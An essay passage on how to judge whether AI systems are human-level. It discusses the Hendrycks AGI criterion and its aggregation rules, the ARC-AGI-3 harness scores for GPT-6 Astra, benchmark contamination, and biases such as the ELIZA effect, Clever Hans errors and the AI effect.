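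Hendrycks and colleagues base their criterion on this theory. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they started with the theory's 16 broad abilities, left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and built ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

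| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The tasks resemble those that psychologists give to people. In the test of adaptation, a part of reasoning, the system sorts cards by an unstated rule and is told only whether each choice was right. In the test of memory storage, a user might ask it to summarise the ending of a draft novel it read the day before. GPT-5 scored zero on storage because it didn't retain information from one conversation to the next.

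The criterion specifies tasks but no fixed set of questions, and people grade the answers by hand. Developers therefore can't train a model on an official answer key, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders may arrive at different totals. In August 2026, their project page still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% is the score of a model from 2025 and is little guide to how current models would do.

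The criterion's reference group is less precise than it looks, although *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the criterion for stating it precisely. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that "well-educated" doesn't mean having a college degree, and that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every dimension tested. Their tasks include geometry, art history, keeping a musical beat and mentally rotating shapes, so many well-educated adults would probably score below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* instead points out that the definition doesn't state whether it is enough for a system to show an ability when prompted.

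### How the verdict depends on aggregation

The totals of 27 and 57 are sums with equal weights, which amount to an arithmetic mean. As Quill's average showed, this rule can hide a severe weakness. Suppose a program scores 90 out of 100 on four abilities and 2 on a fifth, long-term memory, and the testers have agreed to call it human-level at 60. Its arithmetic mean is

$$\frac{4 \times 90 + 2}{5} = 72.4$$

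The geometric mean multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root:

$$(90^4 \times 2)^{1/5} \approx 42.0$$

The minimum is 2. The program is human-level by the arithmetic mean but far below it by the other two rules. The table shows how the results change if the program's memory is better or worse. It also includes a rule like DeepMind's, under which the program passes if most of its scores are at least 60.

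| Rule | Memory 0.02 | Memory 2 | Memory 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 72.0, pass | 72.4, pass | 76.0, pass |
| Geometric mean | 16.7, fail | 42.0, fail | 66.6, pass |
| Minimum | 0.02, fail | 2, fail | 20, fail |
| Most scores at least 60 | 4 of 5, pass | 4 of 5, pass | 4 of 5, pass |

The geometric mean penalizes the weakness and rewards improvement, but it is too sensitive to scores near zero. Raising the memory score from 0.02 to 2 moves the result from 16.7 to 42.0, yet few tests could reliably distinguish those two scores.

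Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes to replace the arithmetic mean in the criterion of Hendrycks and colleagues. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the generalised mean is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

$M_p$ is the arithmetic mean when $p = 1$. It approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0 and the minimum as $p$ approaches minus infinity, so with a lower $p$, strong abilities compensate less for weak ones. Fourati calculates $M_p$ for values of $p$ from −1 to 1 and takes the average. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58%, the total Fourati worked from, to 24%.

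The new figures depend heavily on how zero scores are handled. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other scores are. Fourati's formula avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing zero with 1% instead would give about 39%. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which versions of the model scored between 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because the two percentages are on different scales and there is no particular reason to expect them to agree.

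A better argument for a strict rule is that abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs somewhere to store what is learnt. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They warn that a system with a total of 90% but no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they advise reporting the whole profile along with the total. They also say developers work around weak abilities, for example by putting a whole project's documents into the model's input because it can't remember them. They consider this inefficient and say it fails on tasks that take days or weeks. But where a workaround works, someone who cares about the work has little reason to mark the system down for it.

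Strictness is also hard to apply consistently, because each domain score is itself an average. GPT-5 scores 70% for reasoning despite a zero for adaptation, and Fourati finds that a weighted geometric mean would cut this to 19%. Its auditory processing score would fall from 60% to about 1%, because GPT-5 has zeros for rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart. By the same rule, an adult with a zero for rhythm and full marks for the other auditory skills would get only about 25%.

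Hendrycks and colleagues set their threshold for AGI at 100%, which prevents strong abilities from compensating for weak ones. No domain can exceed its maximum, so the average reaches 100% only if every domain does. The choice between the mean and the minimum matters for a lower threshold, or for a claim that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) avoids compensation more directly. It takes a system's worst result within each family of abilities and sets a threshold that the system must clear in every family. The forecasting site Metaculus similarly requires one system to pass several different tests.

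### When a human test doesn't fit a machine

Using psychological tests to judge AI assumes that a test measures the same ability in a machine as in a person. Raven's Progressive Matrices, which the psychologist John Raven published in 1938, show how this assumption can fail. Each puzzle is a pattern of shapes, often in a three-by-three grid, with one piece missing, and the test-taker chooses the piece that completes it. Psychologists value the test because people who do well on it tend to do well on many other mental tests.

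That interpretation relies on the fact that most people have seen few such puzzles before and have to work out the rules on the spot. A developer can train a program on millions of generated matrices. The program might then get full marks by recognising familiar types of rule, and its score would measure preparation more than reasoning. As with the bar exam, the score also wouldn't show that the program could do the other things that people with that score usually can.

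*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes how this could happen with the foundation's earlier puzzles, which resemble Raven's. A developer asks a model to invent new puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then trains the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, few puzzles of that type would be new to it. The foundation believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. While solving a puzzle written in numbers, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The foundation uses the same colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. This is good evidence that the model had seen such puzzles in training, but it doesn't show how much of the model's success came from that.

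A human test can also underrate a machine. Burden imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that works well on people. The dog would score zero, partly because it can't read, though dogs clearly have some intelligence. Similarly, a program that reasons well but sees poorly could fail Raven's matrices, and its score would be a poor measure of its reasoning.

A deeper disagreement is whether it matters how a machine gets its answers. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) calls two systems weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs, and argues that intelligence lies in the process of trying, failing and revising. Its example is Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices in new experiments better than models designed for those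 experiments. But its predictions often still fit when researchers remove the instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it doesn't use the instructions as people do.

Morris and colleagues take the opposite view and count only what a system can do. That seems right for judging one piece of work. But the process matters for predicting what the system will do next, even to someone who cares only about results, because a method that works on familiar matrices may fail on slightly different ones. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore advise testers to rephrase questions or use similar but distinct ones. Burden wants testers to study how success changes with difficulty. The largest maze that a program can reliably solve is more informative than a success rate of 80%, which depends on the mazes chosen. With Raven's matrices, testers could similarly report how many rules the program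 can handle at once.

### Efficiency of learning

Chollet's solution is to stop measuring intelligence by skill. He argues that, with enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can give a system almost any level of skill even if it has little ability to cope with anything new. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learnt it using abilities that would also serve for other things. A chess program need not have such abilities. Chollet also uses this difference to answer the charge that critics shift the goalposts.

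He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His formula considers a stated range of tasks. For each one, it credits the system for the skill it reaches and for how far the task goes beyond what it was ready for, and divides by what the system had to work with. In simplified form,

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

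Suppose two programs start with no knowledge of chess and reach the same standard, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by this measure. If its designers had supplied a library of openings, that would count as built-in knowledge and reduce its score. The full version of the measure uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can calculate this length exactly for a real system, so the formula serves as a guide to designing tests.

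The formula ranks systems but doesn't specify a human level. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, adds one by defining AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". "Any skill" is a very demanding threshold, and "a human" doesn't specify which people to compare with. The foundation's benchmarks test a small part of this ability. The only prior knowledge that helps with the puzzles is what people pick up early in life, such as that objects persist and can block each other, and the test-taker gets little experience of each puzzle.

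### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of small video games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Each game has at least six levels. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and how to win. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, which would mean the games were probably too alike. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that the organisers use for official scores, and 55 private ones for competitions.

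The score depends on how many actions the player needs, since someone who understands a game wastes few moves. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the system takes a larger number $a$, its credit is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

so, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline keeps only 25% of the credit. Later levels carry more weight than earlier ones.

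ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the foundation set the human baseline. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Because this excludes people who gave up, and half of those who finished needed at least that many actions, an ordinary participant would probably score below 100% on the full set. The foundation's statement that humans can solve all the games doesn't mean that any one person solved them all.

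When the benchmark appeared, every leading model scored below 1%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software through which a model takes the test.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game, but the model has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

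| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. Astra did better at its lowest setting with the adapter than at its highest without it, so being able to keep its earlier work helped more than raising the effort setting. Runs with the adapter also cost less at every setting.

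The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago without writing it down, and the participants had no scratch pad, so a model that loses its reasoning between moves has a handicap they did not have. The Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, because every company's model plays under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. This view has some merit, since deciding what to remember is arguably part of intelligence, and the adapter makes some of those decisions for the model. The foundation now reports both scores, but OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% in its opening summary.

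With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. By this measure, it was more efficient than the typical successful player. But the measure counts only moves in the game and leaves out computation. The best run on the Standard harness cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 a game if it covered each of the 55 semi-private games once. Human participants cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

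The score also doesn't account for what a model learnt before the test. Chollet's own argument implies that a developer could make a model skilled at such games by training it on many similar ones, and the number of moves in the test would then understate the model's experience. The hidden games and the check for similarity make such training harder but don't rule it out.

ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real situations often lack.

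## Why judges credit machines with too much

People often infer more from a machine's behaviour than the behaviour supports. They did this even with one of the first chatbots, which was a very simple program.

### The ELIZA effect

The ELIZA effect is the tendency to read understanding into a program because its output resembles human speech. It is a case of anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human characteristics to things that aren't human.

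The program ELIZA (Weizenbaum, 1966) scans a typed sentence for a keyword, splits the sentence with a template and puts some of the pieces into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it picks out "you" and "me", discards everything before "you", keeps the word in between, and replies "What makes you think I hate you". Weizenbaum compares this to a foreigner who has understood only two words and wants to seem interested.

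Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing without arousing suspicion. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA, crediting it with knowledge and insight that were, in his words, "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". When a reply was relevant, they mistakenly inferred that whatever produced it had understood the remark. Some early users were hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human, and judges in Jones and Bergen's Turing test still chose it over a real person in 23% of games.

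Even for infants, the ability to converse may be a strong cue that something is an agent. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* cites several studies suggesting that infants use this cue. In one, infants of 12 to 13 months watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which answered in beeps.

*Position* (2024), a paper that criticises claims about AGI, argues that when people can't see how a technology works, they fall back on what they know best, which is themselves, and that experts do this too. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found the same habit in an experiment. Participants predicted which options GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and their average predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. This shows that people expect a machine to resemble them, but not that they always overrate it.

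### Style, confidence and conversation

It is less clear that a humanlike style makes a machine seem more intelligent. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes and rate it on five-point scales. Although all of them knew it was a chatbot, 90% rated it at least somewhat intelligent and 75% at least somewhat conscious. GPT-4o may in fact be somewhat intelligent, so the 90% figure isn't evidence of a mistake. But when the researchers asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32.1% of participants mentioned the flow of the conversation, 22.5% the speed of the replies, and only 8.8% intelligence.

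A second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, varied GPT-4o's style. The most humanlike version had a human name, wrote informally, varied its speed and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least humanlike had a robot emoji and a neutral, factual tone. The most humanlike version scored 0.39 points higher for humanlikeness (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.52), but ratings of intelligence, competence and consciousness did not differ significantly. Both versions wrote fluently, so the experiment didn't test the effect of fluency itself. The intelligence rating also had little room to rise if most participants already thought the chatbot intelligent.

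*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) suggests that a little social skill is enough to make a model seem more human. Its experiment varied a model's warmth, competence and empathy, and nearly all the effects came from the first increase above the lowest level. Warmth without competence made the model seem less human.

Stated confidence has a clearer effect. In an experiment with 1,364 participants, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) compared people who saw a model's answer with people who also saw its stated confidence.

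| What participants saw | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Own confidence before | Own confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 63.0% | 69.0% | 66.7% | 77.7% |
| Model's answer and confidence | 62.4% | 69.9% | 68.5% | 84.5% |

The two groups ended about equally accurate, but the group that saw the model's confidence was 6.8 points more confident, or about 0.4 standard deviations. Some of that gap was there at the start, so the effect is probably nearer 5 points. Explanations can mislead in a similar way. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people who read a model's explanations generally overestimated its accuracy.

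*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice that a fluent assistant keeps getting things wrong. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. For the first four discussions, the researchers told the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learnt the correct answer after each discussion, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the model that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48%. The researchers conclude that the two were equally persuasive when participants got no feedback.

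A separate group of students got only 47% of the questions right, about the same as guessing. Participants therefore had little knowledge of their own to check the model against. In another experiment, a conversation persuaded people much more than a bare statement of the answer did. Jones and colleagues measured whether people took advice but not how able they thought the model was. Still, someone judging whether a machine matches experts in a field they don't know is in much the same position as these participants.

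### The Clever Hans error

In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to solve arithmetic problems, and spectators inferred that he could do sums. His owner was unknowingly giving him subtle cues to the right answer (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025, *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*). Judges make the same error when they assume, from a machine's success alone, that it succeeds in the way a person would. Unlike the ELIZA effect, this error doesn't require the machine to have a humanlike manner.

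The skin-cancer program that relied on rulers in photographs is a modern example. Another is neural networks that name the objects in pictures, sometimes more accurately than people. Their accuracy collapses when someone alters the pictures in ways people can't see. Voudouris and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks rely mostly on superficial features such as texture. Computer scientists call this kind of reliance shortcut learning, because the program picks up a statistical association in its training data that gives correct answers for the wrong reasons.

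How much a shortcut matters depends on what is claimed for the program. A program that identifies objects by texture may sort ordinary holiday photographs well, which is enough for someone who only wants them sorted. But its results on the altered pictures refute the claim that it recognises objects as people do. An ordinary test can't reveal the difference if every question contains the cue the program relies on.

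### Names that assume the conclusion

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised his fellow AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names that he called "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who labels a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needs proving, and may mislead "a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something.

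Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, applies the criticism to benchmarks, which researchers often name after the skill they hope to test. Her examples include the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Machines outscored people on these benchmarks, and one headline announced that "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". The benchmarks tested only narrow versions of the skills they were named after, and machines could score well on many of them by using shortcuts. Here the cue is a word such as "reading", and the judge infers that the machine has everything the word means when it describes a person.

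Descriptions of AI systems can also lead people to credit them with too much. Mitchell quotes an IBM executive who said that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and a lead researcher on AlphaGo who said that the program "thought it would win". Engineers may intend such words as shorthand, but Mitchell argues that they mislead the public and can also shape how experts think about their own systems.

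The headlines show that journalists repeated the benchmarks' names, but not what they would have written if the names had been different. An experiment provides better evidence that description alone can change a judgement. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch a video of under five minutes or no video. The three videos presented language models as machines, tools or companions and were otherwise as alike as the researchers could make them. People who saw the companion video credited language models with more of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things, than the other groups did. A follow-up with 604 people nine months later gave the same result. The machine and tool videos did not change these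 beliefs, so it may be easier to persuade people that a model has a mind than to persuade them that it doesn't. The effect of a benchmark's title is probably smaller, because a single word is a much weaker influence than a video that openly presents a model as a companion.

### From exam results to other abilities

*Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) quotes a newspaper article which reported that ChatGPT could score in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, then immediately described its ability to lie as "more human". In such cases, the judge sees a high score on a test designed for people and infers that the machine has the abilities that usually come with that score in a person. Mitchell warned against making this inference from the bar exam.

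For people, this inference is often sound. Burden notes that universities use entrance tests because they expect a good score to reflect subject knowledge, work ethic and problem-solving, and so to predict success in a degree. But that expectation depends on a correlation among human candidates. Suppose that their bar exam scores correlate at 0.5 with the quality of their later legal work, and that both follow a normal distribution. (The 0.5 is invented.) A candidate at the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so the best estimate of their legal work is

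$$0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$$

standard deviations above the mean, or about the 74th percentile. A machine's exam result supplies the 1.28 but not the 0.5. To get that figure, someone would have to compare machines' exam scores with their legal work, and the correlation could turn out to be higher, lower or close to zero.

People seem to assume that an AI agent's different abilities are closely related. In an experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected this even after they had seen evidence to the contrary. Participants also tended to overestimate the agents' performance relative to their own.

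Judges can also wrongly assume that a machine that passes a hard test could pass an easier one. This is nearly always true of people, but Burden asks what to make of a chess program that could beat a world champion and still lose to an amateur. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers found adult intelligence tests comparatively easy and a one-year-old's perception and movement very hard. Mitchell therefore objects to DeepMind's description of Go as one of "the most challenging of domains", because that reflects how hard the game is for people. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that any impressive result is progress towards general intelligence. His brother compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. This argument is weaker against a system that does well on many unrelated tasks, because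 testers can check a broad range of abilities directly and have less need to infer them from one result.

### Judges with something at stake

Many of the people who judge whether AI has reached human level stand to gain or lose from the answer. The trade publication R&D World collected several such verdicts in 2026. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thought the field was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, said AGI had already arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has criticised such claims for more than two decades, called large language models "deeply flawed imitators" that exploit the ELIZA effect.

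Each verdict suits the person who gave it, but that doesn't show that self-interest produced it. A belief that AGI is close helps companies attract money and staff, and a critic who has long predicted failure would be embarrassed by success. However, people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to join AI companies, so their belief may have come before their stake in the company. Huang's claim also depends heavily on his definition, under which an AI agent need only create an app that is briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero, which he would be unlikely to volunteer if he were trying to exaggerate.

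To show that having a stake changes judges' verdicts, researchers would need to give a stake to randomly chosen judges and compare their verdicts with those of other judges who saw the same evidence. Public statements can't show this, and some count against it. R&D World reports that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning whose best-known essay argued for the power of sheer computation, publicly came to agree with Marcus about the limits of language models.

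The evidence is firmer that interested parties choose which results to emphasise. OpenAI, for example, gave only the higher of GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores in the opening summary of its launch page. Research on bias deserves the same scrutiny. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues worked at Google Research, and their finding that humanlike design doesn't always increase trust is convenient for a company with a chatbot. That is a good reason to examine the study's design closely, but not to dismiss its result.

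People can make these mistakes in good faith. Clever Hans's owner deceived himself along with everyone else, and even McDermott, after several pages of harsh criticism, wrote that most AI workers "are responsible people who are aware of the pitfalls".

### When attributing a mind is reasonable

A judge who sees a mind in a machine may still be right. Turing pointed out that nobody can check another person's feelings either, and people also attribute minds to animals because of how they behave. Voudouris and colleagues describe what they call the cognition thesis, the view that very different kinds of system can have cognition if their parts are arranged in the right way. Researchers have applied it to bees and octopuses, and someone who accepts it there needs a further argument to exclude computers. *Position* acknowledges that people may anthropomorphise a system whether or not the resulting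 judgement is accurate, so showing that a belief began as anthropomorphism does not refute it. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* goes too far the other way when it asserts that chatbots show no heightened cognitive ability and "simply provide efficient outputs", a claim that also needs evidence.

The strength of the inference depends on what else could have produced the behaviour. Write $U$ for the hypothesis that a system understands and $B$ for the behaviour. Bayes' rule, in terms of odds, is then

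$$\frac{P(U \mid B)}{P(\text{not } U \mid B)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not } U)} \times \frac{P(B \mid U)}{P(B \mid \text{not } U)}$$

The last fraction measures how strongly the behaviour supports understanding. ELIZA's template turns "It seems that you hate me" into the same kind of reply whether or not anything understands the sentence, so the fraction is no more than 1 and the reply is no evidence of understanding. Before chatbots existed, the ability to hold a conversation was excellent evidence, because nothing without a mind could do it. It is weaker evidence from a model that has learnt from enormous amounts of human conversation. A correct solution to an unfamiliar kind of problem is stronger evidence, since memory and shortcuts are less likely to produce it.

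Spectators overestimated the horse Clever Hans because they hadn't considered that he might be responding to his owner's cues. But if a sceptic assumes there must always be some such trick, no behaviour could ever count as evidence of understanding.

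## Why judges credit machines with too little

A sceptic who always suspects a trick will underrate any machine that succeeds without one. Judges also underrate machines when they think less of a task because a machine has mastered it, misread the cause of a failure, insist on the human way of doing things, or mark work down because a machine made it.

### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. In *Machines Who Think*, the AI historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple informal problem, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, adds that the critics say a task needs no intelligence only after a machine has done it. Their criterion for intelligence therefore seems to be whatever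 AI can't do yet.

Critics have not always changed their criteria after a machine succeeded. Jefferson and Polanyi dismissed chess as bound by rules in 1949, almost fifty years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Anyone who shared their view could fairly say in 1997 that chess had never been their criterion. The timing of an objection is a useful check, because a critic who named the missing ability before the machine succeeded did not change the criterion in response.

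Krašovec also suggests that people deny that current machines are intelligent because they are sure the machines aren't aware. On this account, people experience their own intelligence as awareness, so they find it hard to imagine one without the other. Krašovec illustrates this conjecture with the writings of AI's academic critics, but it doesn't seem to fit ordinary users. Going by the ratings that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues collected, at least 65% of people must have thought GPT-4o both somewhat intelligent and somewhat conscious. Krašovec's logical point, that a machine's lack of awareness wouldn't show that it lacks intelligence, is sounder.

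### When the retreat is justified

Chollet thinks the critics were often right to retreat. He quotes a complaint about the double standard: "If I beat the world's chess champion, I'd be regarded as highly bright." That is a safe inference about a person, who has to learn chess using general abilities. In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell listed some of what chess involves, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Chollet agrees that human players need these abilities but denies that a program needs any of them. After Deep Blue's victory, researchers found that the program and what they had learnt from building it were useful only for similar board games.

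On this view, the intelligence behind a chess program belongs to its engineers, and the program is no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it. Learning from data doesn't settle whether a program is intelligent either. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

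Chollet's reply works when people used a task as a proxy for general ability and a machine's success showed that the proxy was bad. Suppose someone in 1975 was 90% sure that any program that could beat the world chess champion could also plan, learn from books and cope with new problems. When Deep Blue won but could do none of those other things, the sensible response was to abandon that belief rather than call Deep Blue intelligent because of it.

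McCorduck's complaint applies to critics who change their criterion without making such a discovery. They may be unable to say what the machine lacks, or they may name something that many people also lack.

The historical record doesn't show which kind of critic was more common, because for decades nearly every successful program was built for a single task, and a careful critic and a prejudiced one would have reacted in the same way. They should disagree about a system that succeeds at many tasks nobody designed it for, and Chollet's reply is much weaker in that case. A large language model isn't built for one task as a chess program is, and GPT-6 Astra got its high scores on games that Chollet's own foundation designed to test learning. A critic can still suspect that training covered similar games, but should then give evidence or propose a way to test for it.

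Chollet doesn't think people are good judges of unfamiliar minds. He writes that they recognise intelligence in humanlike behaviour, such as language or tool use, and miss it in behaviour they can't relate to, such as an octopus's camouflage.

### What counts as human

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin use the name "AI effect" for a different finding, that people who are reminded of advances in AI rate distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. In 2023 they published five studies with 5,111 participants in total. They first divided human attributes into those that people thought AI could share, such as logic and language, and those that people thought distinctively human, such as having a personality or beliefs. In the main experiment, according to Stanford GSB, the business school where Monin teaches, about 800 people read either an article called "The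 Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one on the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. In another of the studies, merely mentioning advances in AI produced the effect.

This is related to redefining intelligence, since in both cases people respond to AI's progress by giving more weight to what machines seem to lack. But the participants rated what is essential to being human, which includes more than intelligence. Someone can consistently believe that logic takes intelligence and that friendship matters more to being human. McCorduck's critics also demoted whatever the machine had mastered. The nearest equivalent here would have been lower ratings for attributes people share with AI, such as logic or language, but Santoro and Monin report in an article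 for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that participants did not rate these as less essential.

The finding could still affect verdicts on human-level AI, because a judge who takes "human-level" to mean "having what makes us human" might raise the standard with every advance. The studies didn't test this, since no participant judged how intelligent a machine was. Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known, and they wonder whether people who now use such tools every day would react the same way.

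### Misreading a failure

Anthropocentric bias means holding machines to human standards or ways of working without justification. Millière and Rathkopf call one form of it auxiliary oversight, the assumption that a failure always shows a missing ability. An animal that ignores a mark on its face in a mirror, for instance, may recognise itself but have no interest in removing the mark.

Millière and Rathkopf's clearest example with language models comes from Hu and Frank, who tested models on subject-verb agreement. One method was to ask a model which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied." The other was to compare the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. The second method often gave better results. A model can therefore follow a grammar rule in its predictions and still answer a question about that rule incorrectly.

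The question is therefore an unfair test of the model's sensitivity to grammar, though a fair one of whether it could mark pupils' sentences.

Sometimes a model needs only more computation to answer correctly. Geiping and colleagues built one that can repeat an internal calculation many times before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. With few repetitions the model answered that the jars were too big, and with more it correctly chose the glow sticks.

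In very simple cases, researchers can look inside a model and see what went wrong. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept interfering with its performance on new sums. The interference stopped when the memorised answers disappeared later in training. A tester who looked only at the wrong answers might have concluded that the network had no general method. This is unusually direct evidence that a system can have an ability and still fail, but it comes from a toy problem, and researchers can seldom trace a large model's failures so precisely.

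### Dismissing an unfamiliar method

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a machine's method because people don't use it. They imagine a model that has learnt a general procedure for addition different from the human one. In their view this model can add, whereas a model that looks up its answers in a giant table of memorised sums can't, because it fails on any sum that isn't in the table. They judge both models by how general the method is, not by how closely it resembles a person's.

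It would likewise be chauvinism to say that Deep Blue doesn't really play chess well because it relies on mechanical search. Chollet's complaint that its method is no use outside board games isn't chauvinism, because it is about generality.

One objection is that human thought has to be the standard, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and language models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to begin with human abilities, but they treat these as a guide to what to look for, not a list of requirements. If the definition of an ability includes the biology behind it, no experiment could show that a machine has the ability.

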